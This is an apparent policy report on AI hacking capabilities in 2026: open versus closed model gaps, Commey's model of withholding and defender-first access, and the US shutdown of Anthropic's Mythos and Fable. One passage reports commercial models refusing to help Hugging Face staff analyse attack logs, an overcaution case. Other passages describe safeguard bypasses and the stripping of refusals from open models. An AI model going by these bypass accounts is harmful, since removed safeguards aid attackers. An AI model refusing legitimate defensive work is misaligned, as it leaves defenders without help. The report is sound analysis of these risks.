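There is good evidence that a rival company can independently reach the same ability. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in two of ten attempts. It also scored 71.4 percent on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, slightly above Mythos Preview's 68.6 percent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

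*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), a joint report by UK AISI and CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that Kimi K3 completed the simulation in one of ten attempts. By then, four publicly released closed models had completed it, the best of them in seven of ten. Within months of one company first demonstrating this ability, it was available, though much less reliably, in a model that anyone could download.

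| Route | What the recipient gets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or leak | The complete model | Llama in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024; a successful thief may keep quiet |
| Open release | The complete model | R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026 |
| Distillation | A different model with some of the same abilities | DeepSeek's smaller models in 2025; Anthropic's accusations in 2026 |
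| Resold or fraudulent access | Use of the model until the provider stops it | The accounts in Anthropic's accusations in 2026 |
| Independent development | A different model with similar abilities | GPT-5.5 and The Last Ones in 2026 |

Outsiders can find it hard to tell the routes apart. Jian was thought to be APT31's own work until Check Point traced it to the NSA in 2021. Outsiders also can't tell from Kimi K3's scores how much of its ability came from Moonshot's own research and how much, if Anthropic is right, came from Claude's answers.

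Commey's model shows why closing one route may achieve little. Suppose an attacker could use any of three independent routes, each with a constant chance of success over time and an average wait of three years. The rates add, so the first success comes after one year on average. If a company blocks one route completely, the average rises only to 18 months. A single event, such as a change in the law, could affect several routes at once, so assuming independence may make the delay look shorter or longer than it would be.

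What counts as a success also depends on the task. Commey judges a substitute separately for each capability, so a model might be adequate for finding flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion. Kimi K3 came close to leading American models on popular benchmarks in July, but it was a poor substitute for an attacker who needed to write exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine. In a test of that ability, it did not manage to run code of its choice in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

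### Can a developer remove the dangerous knowledge first?

Users can train away an open-weight model's safeguards, so a developer that wants a lasting limit on what every copy can do might try to keep dangerous skills out of the model. Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text.

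Moonshot had noticed that the model became better at hacking as this training continued. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced the improvement to security material in the general data and to some practice tasks that involved security. For the public release, Moonshot removed both but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to write a working exploit. A version trained without the removal succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version succeeded on 81 percent. Kimi K3 had scored 33 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

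The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. The effect may be larger on harder problems, since the unfiltered version scored close to the maximum. Still, someone using the released model would get a working exploit for most of the flaws in the test.

This is likely because writing an exploit uses many of the same skills as writing and debugging any other program. Removing all of those skills would leave a model few programmers wanted. The new model also started from Kimi K3, so it probably kept what Kimi K3 had learned about security. A user could try to restore some of what Moonshot removed by training the model on public security material, but the two scores don't show how much work that would take.

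Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It did not say that the released model was harmless, but it did say that Kimi K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models would let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

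### What do attackers already have?

Moonshot's reasoning is a version of the marginal risk argument, which Commey attributes to Kapoor and colleagues. They hold that people should judge an open model by the harm it makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. If an attacker could do the same thing with a search engine, an older model or a free hacking program, withholding the new model prevents little harm and still deprives everyone else of it.

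Recent attacks provide some support for this. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers exploited known weaknesses, and the AI tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked.

How much a release adds also depends on who receives it. In Commey's model, a capable attacker finds a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year, which gives a 61 percent chance of having one within a year. At the end of that year, a released model therefore adds only 39 percent as much expected capability for this attacker as for someone who could not find a substitute. The rate is an assumption, but the reasoning fits the earlier cases reasonably well. EternalBlue probably added more to North Korea's capabilities than to Russia's, and a lone hacker with no substitute might gain the most from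 a model.

Moonshot compared Kimi K3, its open model, with closed models, but an attacker who uses a closed model faces refusals and monitoring, and may lose the account. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack networks. An open model can therefore significantly help an attacker even if it is less capable than a closed one.

A developer can also compare each new release only with the last one. Ten releases may then add a lot together, even though none looks dangerous compared with the one before. Comparing every release with what was available on a fixed date avoids this problem, but it may lead people to blame the latest developer for abilities that attackers already had.

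According to the NCSC's account of the recent attacks, the AI tools did nothing new but made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly predicts that AI will affect the speed and scale of attacks more than the attackers' goals. A comparison based only on whether an attack was already possible will miss the harm from a large increase in the number of attacks.

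### Organisations that patch slowly

That increase would fall most heavily on what Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call "trailing-edge organizations". These organisations run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. Murphy and Stone argue that many of them have escaped attack because skilled attackers are scarce, and an attack that takes days of a skilled person's time has to earn enough to pay for it.

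Suppose a criminal can expect to make $1,000 on average from attacking a small company. An attack that takes $5,000 of labour would lose money. If a model can do the same work for a few hundred dollars, the attack becomes profitable, even though the company's defences are no worse and the model has found no new kind of attack.

Few companies are ready for this. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy to install security updates within two weeks. After the Astra result, Haigh advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days. He thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, and he expected open models with similar abilities during 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro's test is also relevant, because recently disclosed flaws remain open only where owners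 are slow to patch.

Defenders can use the same models, and large technology companies already use AI to find flaws in their own code. Murphy and Stone accept that this may favour defenders at companies with the money and staff to act on the results. It helps much less at a company that already has a backlog of uninstalled patches. In ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blames years of neglected basic security for the weaknesses that AI is exposing.

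An attack like NotPetya harms slow organisations and also costs their customers money. Haigh advises organisations to replace or take offline any internet-facing systems they cannot scan, patch or monitor, and to assume until then that somebody may already have broken in.

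## When does withholding a powerful model reduce harm?

Withholding a model can give slow organisations more time to repair their systems, but only until attackers get something comparable, such as an open-weight model. Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models range from about three to ten months.

### How long does a lead last?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about three months. He used the Progress Index, a general score that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, scored 337 points, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2,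 scored 368.

By this method, the gap grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI released its weights on 4 November. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on its release, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind. If this pattern continues, an open model will usually take between two and six months to match a new closed one.

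The research group Epoch AI also looks for when closed models first reached the same level, but it has a separate index for hacking ability. Lee and Barry (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model on that index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Their figure dates from 16 October, before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Epoch's general index, open models had been four months behind on average since January, according to a May entry in its *Open-weight models*.

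### Why a general score can mislead

An index combines results from many tests, so two models with the same total can differ widely on any one task. Kimi K3 nearly matched leading American models on popular benchmarks but could not write the Chrome exploits that those models wrote. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, leads Raschka's comparison of open models even though Moonshot removed security material from its training. The three-month figure may therefore understate how long an attacker would have to wait for an equally good hacking tool.

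The gap also varies among hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks, which test particular skills, and on simulated attacks on whole networks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. In The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. Its average result there only matched that of Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or has trouble following a long plan.

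On some tests the gap is very small. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected companies about four months before GLM-5.3 came out.

Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes a test in which the evaluation company Vals had models break into simulated company networks. An open model from DeepSeek achieved 73 percent of the goals, and a restricted OpenAI model achieved 81 percent. The difference was larger in the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's. DeepSeek's model achieved 21 of the 31 goals in that scenario, and OpenAI's achieved 27.

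Benchmarks with public data may make open models look better than they are. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, compared results on 17 benchmarks. Open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on benchmarks with public data, but by eight to ten months on those with private data. A likely explanation is that some developers train their models to do well on the public ones.

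Most comparisons also assume that the user has a large server. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, put the gap at 4.4 months, based on how long a task models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But in Mozilla's figures, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scored 23 points below. A hobbyist would therefore wait longer than 4.4 months for a substitute that runs at home, though renting a larger machine would avoid the extra wait.

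| Source | What it compares | How far open models are behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General score | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General score, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public ones, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2 |
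| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated attacks on networks | Nearly 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Score for hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

These figures depend on public release dates, but Raschka points out that a company may have had an equally good private model earlier. An attacker might steal a model or misuse a hosted one instead of waiting for an open release, and might then need weeks to turn the new ability into an attack. The delay that matters when deciding whether to withhold a model could therefore be shorter or longer than any number in the table.

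### An older question from software security

Researchers who find a software flaw commonly tell the maker first and publish the details once a patch is ready. In 2020, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more, and warned that norms from software security may not transfer to AI. According to Commey's summary of their argument, the answer depends partly on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and on whether defenders can absorb it and deploy a fix.

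Publishing a software flaw often does well by both standards, because somebody else may find the flaw anyway and the software's maker can offer every user the same patch. AI research can produce abilities that have no comparable fix. If a model writes convincing fraudulent messages, for example, no patch can make the people who receive them less likely to believe them. A model that finds software flaws is an intermediate case, because makers can patch each flaw it finds, but those patches don't remove its ability to find more.

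### Who would get a substitute anyway?

Commey models these considerations as rates. If a developer withholds a model, each group of people, *i*, obtains an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant rate of λ_i (lambda) per year. The chance that the group still has no substitute after *t* years is therefore exp(−λ_i·t), and the average wait is 1/λ_i years.

If the developer releases the model, everyone has it at once. Let *q* stand for how useful the model is to the group. Release makes a difference at time *t* only if the group would otherwise still have no substitute, so the expected capability it adds is

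q × exp(−λ_i·t)

Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, and 0.70 a year for defenders, which mean average waits of about 13 and 17 months. The rate for opportunists, who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get, is close to zero.

| Time since the decision | Added for sophisticated adversaries | Added for defenders | Added for opportunists |
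|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 0.73q | 0.79q | Nearly q |
| One year | 0.39q | 0.50q | Nearly q |
| Two years | 0.15q | 0.25q | Nearly q |

At these rates, withholding a model reduces defenders' access more than it reduces the access of the adversaries it targets. Commey also adds up each group's access over all future years, giving less weight to later years. With his discount rate of 35 percent a year, withholding leaves sophisticated adversaries with 73 percent of the access that release would give them, and defenders with 67 percent. The adversaries keep the larger share whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

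Restrictions can also slow defenders who already have an account with a provider. Commey describes how an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, in July 2026. The company's staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Nobody has repeated the analysis under controlled conditions, so the case doesn't show how often refusals hinder defenders.

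### Why this does not settle whether to release

In the table, release helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated adversaries, but it helps opportunists most. Whether total harm falls depends on what each group does with the model.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a unit of capability prevents one unit of harm when defenders have it and causes one unit when sophisticated adversaries have it. If *q* is 1 for everyone, release after a year prevents 0.50 units of harm and causes 0.39, a net gain of 0.11. Release is still worthwhile if opportunists cause 0.05 units of harm with the same capability, but it does more harm than good if they cause 0.2.

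The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. After one year at the baseline rates, release adds more to sophisticated adversaries than to defenders if the model is at least 1.3 times as useful to the adversaries as to the defenders. Defenders can also find substitutes faster than adversaries do. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, so after a year release has added 3.7 times as much to the adversaries as to the defenders. Large technology companies facing a small, isolated terrorist group might be in this position.

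Publishing a model's weights also causes some lasting losses, because nobody can recall the weights. If a hostile state already has an equally good model, the only remaining reasons to withhold the model are to prevent misuse by others and to avoid these losses.

Commey combined these considerations to compare four policies. A developer could keep the model behind a controlled service, give it to selected defenders before publishing the weights, publish the weights at once with safeguards, or publish them with few restrictions. With his baseline numbers, giving defenders a head start did best, slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. The best head start lasted 1.72 years, but he warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he set.

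Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards did best in 44 percent of them, a head start for defenders in 31 percent, controlled access in 18 percent and release with few restrictions in 7 percent. These percentages depend on the range he chose for each assumption, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access did best in 8 percent of combinations when he narrowed the ranges and in 32 percent when he widened them. It also did best far more often when he assumed more misuse by opportunists.

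The good result for open release with safeguards depends on the safeguards deterring casual users. Commey's baseline assumes that they prevent 62 percent of opportunistic misuse, even though skilled users can remove them. That figure may be too high. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models, and Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while keeping most of its normal abilities. A casual user might not go to that trouble, but could download an altered copy once somebody posts one.

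### The chance of a real head start

Giving a model to selected defenders first, known as defender-first access, creates a head start only if they finish deploying protection before the adversary gets a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone.

Let μ (mu) be the rate at which defenders deploy protection, so that deployment takes 1/μ years on average. Let λ_S be the sophisticated adversary's rate, and τ (tau) the length of the window in years. The chance that the defenders finish at about time *t* is proportional to μ × exp(−μt). The chance that the adversary still has no substitute at that moment is exp(−λ_S·t). Multiplying these and adding up the results for every moment from the start of the window to its end gives

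μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The fraction on the left is the chance that the defenders would finish before the adversary if the window never closed. The part on the right is the chance that at least one side finishes before the public release.

The table uses Commey's rate of 0.95 for the adversary. The deployment times are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

| Average deployment time | Four-month window | Eight-month window | No public release |
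|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 25% | 37% | 51% |
| Six months | 42% | 58% | 68% |
| Two months | 78% | 85% | 86% |

Faster deployment helps more than a longer window. If deployment takes six months, doubling the window from four months to eight raises the chance of a real head start from 42 to 58 percent. Keeping the four-month window and cutting deployment to two months raises that chance to 78 percent. A developer may therefore protect people better by paying for engineers to fix and test software than by delaying the public release.

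A rate of 0.95 may also be too slow for today's models, since it means the adversary waits more than a year on average. With a four-month window and an average wait of 6.5 months, in line with Lee and Barry's gap for hacking, the chance of a head start is 38 percent if deployment takes six months and 71 percent if it takes two. With the same window and an average wait of three months, close to Raschka's general gap, the chances are 29 and 58 percent.

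In Commey's example of a nearly useless window, the adversary waits three months on average and the defenders take two years. A one-year window gives the defenders an 11 percent chance of a head start, and a longer window barely changes that chance.

The formula treats the defenders as one organisation that either has protection or lacks it. In practice, a software company may repair a flaw within weeks while some of its customers never install the patch. The formula also leaves out the risk that a selected defender leaks the weights, as seems to have happened with Llama in 2023.

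### How realistic are the assumptions?

The rates are guesses, as Commey says. He lists several things nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute and how much harm would come from people who could attack only because of a public release.

A constant rate means the adversary is as likely to get a substitute in the first week as in any later week. This may suit theft, which could happen at any time, but it suits independent development less well because a competitor needs months to train a comparable model. Suppose instead that a substitute always arrives exactly 6.5 months after the developer's decision. The adversary then cannot interrupt a four-month window, and the chance of a head start rises from 38 to 49 percent with six-month deployment and from 71 to 86 percent with two-month deployment. But withholding the model beyond 6.5 months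 would not delay that adversary any further. Assuming a constant rate can therefore understate the benefit of short windows and overstate the benefit of long ones.

Commey also assumes that one group's progress does not affect another's, but when a company publishes a powerful open model, attackers and defenders get it on the same day. Defenders can also help attackers by accident, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Firefox security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. If selected defenders use their head start to publish many fixes, users who are slow to update may be in more danger for a while than before.

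The model treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, but many are somewhere in between. GLM-5.2 stalled partway through AISI's simulated intrusion, but it might be enough for someone who needs help with one step of an attack. Price matters too. AISI estimated that a long run of a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was much weaker at that task, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5.

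Finally, the hardware that a model needs delays some users more than others. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, a requirement that a national laboratory can meet much sooner than a small hospital. When the formal model includes such delays, immediate release beats a defender-first window only if defenders start using the weights sooner than sophisticated adversaries do.

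### What experts and forecasters expected

Halstead and Righetti also estimated how much damage destructive worms would do if an open model without safeguards let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write exploits as powerful as EternalBlue. They call this scenario "Elite Exploit Uplift".

In their risk model, which counts only the first major attack in a year, the scenario adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion to expected annual damage. When they asked people directly to estimate the total damage from all such attacks in 2026, the median estimates were two to five times as high with the scenario as without it, and reached tens of billions of dollars.

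The direct estimates are hard to reconcile with the historical record. If a fivefold increase brings the total to tens of billions of dollars, the respondents must have expected at least several billion a year without any improvement in AI. By Halstead and Righetti's figures, WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion, or around $0.4 billion a year when spread over the 26 years from 1998 to 2023. The respondents may have allowed for a small chance of a far worse worm, which would raise the average considerably. The relative increase is probably more informative than the dollar amounts, but the sample was small.

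Halstead and Righetti also asked about two alternatives to unrestricted open release: hosted access with safeguards, and early defender access, in which vetted defenders use an unrestricted model for four months before the developer publishes the weights.

The median expert and the median superforecaster thought each of these would reduce the risk from worms, but people within both groups disagreed a great deal about how much.

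Part of the disagreement is about which attackers would cause the damage. Respondents said that safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers, and that capable ones could probably get around them. People who mostly fear states will therefore expect a smaller benefit than people who fear lone hackers. Halstead and Righetti's other estimates suggest that lone hackers matter a lot in this case, since the exploit is the main thing they lack.

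People also disagreed about how much defenders could do in four months. Several doubted that this was enough time, and some argued that publishing the weights afterwards would undo much of the benefit. Reasonable people could reach different conclusions using Commey's formula, which gives a 78 percent chance of a real head start if they expect deployment to take two months and 42 percent if they expect it to take six.

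Giving defenders a head start before a model's weights are published lets them repair flaws they find with it, and those repairs remain useful after publication. But attackers can still use the published model on software that defenders never checked, on new code, and on systems whose owners have not installed the patches.

At the time of the survey, models were good at finding flaws but poor at writing exploits. The median expert expected the scenario to happen in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti later considered both dates conservative because of Mythos Preview, but they thought the scenario had not yet happened because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards.

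GLM-5.3 brings this scenario closer, because anyone can download it and it did nearly as well as Mythos Preview on one exploit test. But that test involved web browser flaws, and an attacker usually has to get the victim to open a page before such an exploit works, whereas EternalBlue needed no action by the victim. The test also measured what the model could do by itself, while the scenario is about what a moderately skilled person could do with its help.

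### Who decides when to stop withholding?

The company that trained a model usually decides whether to withhold it, and its interests may differ from the public's. Commey points out that controlled access protects subscription income and keeps customers dependent on the provider, whether or not it improves security. A company that earns this income but does not suffer the harm to unprotected defenders may withhold a model for too long. A company can also release weights too readily, for example to win users from a competitor, if misuse will harm other people.

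Commey recommends that developers decide when to end a defender-first period based on what defenders have done, such as testing patches and covering the open-source software that others depend on. A fixed date could arrive before anyone is safer. He also recommends that developers reconsider a decision when a foreign company publishes the weights of a comparable model, when the cost of running a model falls sharply, or when defenders fail to deploy what they promised.

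Some of these milestones are easier to check than others. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used public records to show that companies with early access to Mythos Preview more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, compared with Chinese and Russian companies that had no access. The records also show when a company fixed a flaw, but not whether its customers installed the patch.

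## What happened when access to powerful models was restricted in 2026?

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two most capable models for every customer, within hours of receiving a US government order restricting who could use them. Nobody has been able to withdraw a leaked exploit from everyone who has it. Later in the year, the government began influencing when American companies could release new models, and the companies themselves held back some models and research results.

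### From a limited release to a shutdown

Anthropic imposed the first restriction itself in April, when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it publicly because the model was so good at finding software flaws. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing. The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI on plans* reports that the NSA was soon using Mythos to look for flaws in government software. Mythos also prompted the White House, which had spent a year removing rules on AI, to consider reviewing new models before release.

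President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that set up a voluntary review of AI models. Agencies had until 1 August to design it (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). The NSA would run classified tests as part of the review (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). Developers could give the government a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The order explicitly did not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

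Ten days later, on a Friday afternoon, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even if that person lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Fable is a limited version of Mythos that Anthropic had released widely that week, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

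On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added more safeguards, and Anthropic said it would restore access the next day (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*).

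When OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 companies got access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI confirmed in its launch announcement that it was limiting the preview at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

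### Why the government acted

The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic described the method as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find.

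Press reports described a more serious problem. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the model's full hacking abilities, such as finding zero-days and writing exploits for them. Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) mentions another report, based on one source, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter.

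Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave the official reason at a congressional hearing in July. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model." S&P Global (2026) reports that he credited the technical assessment to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. He would not confirm or deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House before the letter went out.

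Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the bypass minor, and outsiders had little evidence to check its account against. But its more general objection does not depend on the details. It said that no provider could currently make a model resist every bypass, so a government that recalled models over narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new releases. OpenAI's own tests of Astra support the first part of this argument, because the model did not refuse every prompt designed to trick it. The tests don't show how serious a bypass must be to justify a recall.

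### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has often sent such letters to American chip companies about specific buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). The letter to Anthropic was unprecedented in covering every foreign national in the world.

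It gave two legal grounds. A 2018 law lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department can also require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for applying it to people from every country.

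The June letter also gave "export" a new meaning. It applied to the model itself and treated remote access as a release of controlled technology, even though someone who uses Fable over the internet never receives the weights. The encryption rules of the 1990s had tried to stop copies from leaving the country. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote use of software was not an export if the user received neither the underlying technology nor the source code. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had extended controls to model weights.

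Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the department regulate remote access. The bill suggests that the department did not already have this power, though Congress sometimes passes laws just to remove doubt. If the department's reading is right, many cloud companies with foreign customers or employees could need licences too.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers. The end of the controls may have made the case moot. If so, whether remote use is an export could remain unresolved until the government imposes similar controls again.

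### What the shutdown could do

After EternalBlue leaked, Microsoft could protect only the computers whose owners installed its patch. Anthropic, by contrast, ended all use of Fable 5 through its service in one evening, and its customers did not have to do anything.

A shutdown only stops future use, though, so anyone who had already used Fable to find a flaw or write an exploit kept the result. The episode is good evidence that a provider can withdraw a model quickly. But nobody has shown publicly that the shutdown prevented an attack, so it is hard to tell from this episode how much a withdrawal improves safety.

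The loss of access was also much broader than the order required. The government had restricted foreigners, but Americans lost access as well, including companies that used the models to defend their systems. A provider can usually see which country a request seems to come from, but not the user's citizenship, and an American company's account may have users from a dozen countries. The exemptions of 26 June avoided this problem because they applied to approved organisations and covered their foreign employees too. Checking an organisation is slower than checking an account's location, but it gives an authority a better idea of who will use the model and for what.

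The government also could only restrict models from companies it could give orders to. It could not withdraw GLM-5.2, for example, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released that same month.

### The case for acting early

Hoefer, a government relations strategist, distinguishes two ways of deciding when to control a model. An authority can ask whether the model lets an adversary do much more than existing tools do, which is the marginal risk argument that Moonshot AI used for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Or it can act whenever a model has a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic used the first approach to defend Fable, saying that other models could find the same flaws.

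A reasonable argument for the second approach is that a government that waits for proof may act too late, since, as Hoefer says, nobody can "un-export" a capability after it has spread. This approach is also easier to administer, because judging whether a model adds anything new requires up-to-date knowledge of every comparable model in the world, and Hoefer doubts that the agencies have it.

The argument about irreversibility is much stronger for open weights than for hosted access. A government can let people use a hosted model, wait for evidence of harm and then have the provider withdraw it, as the June shutdown showed. Waiting is riskier if an adversary may be distilling the model or preparing to steal its weights, because the adversary would keep what it had copied. If the single-source report about a China-linked group is true, it would therefore justify the letter better than the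 bypass that Anthropic described.

### Was it arbitrary?

Many critics accepted that a government might need to restrict a model but objected to how the administration did it. On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Hoefer noted that CAISI already tested leading models, but there was no published standard for which test results would lead to which restrictions.

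Kessler confirmed that the letter had also not gone through an interagency review, and said that none was necessary. The State, Defense and Energy departments have a say in ordinary licence applications. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. In response to calls for more rules, Kessler said he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

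Some people suspected that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the Commerce Department's order. The Pentagon had been in a legal fight with the company since February, after designating it a supply-chain risk, and Just Security found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic's models. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens this suspicion, because it shows that officials were also worried about other companies' models. But the treatment still differed, since OpenAI received a request before its launch rather than an order afterward, as Anthropic had.

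The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It raises more concern about what a president could do with secret rules, such as giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or delaying a company whose competitor he has invested in. It recommends that Congress let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court. In June, Anthropic asked for a similar process, set out in law, that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

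### Do open models make such controls pointless?

During the shutdown, Uren argued in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". He expects that everyone will eventually have a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and thinks governments should focus on securing systems instead of banning exports.

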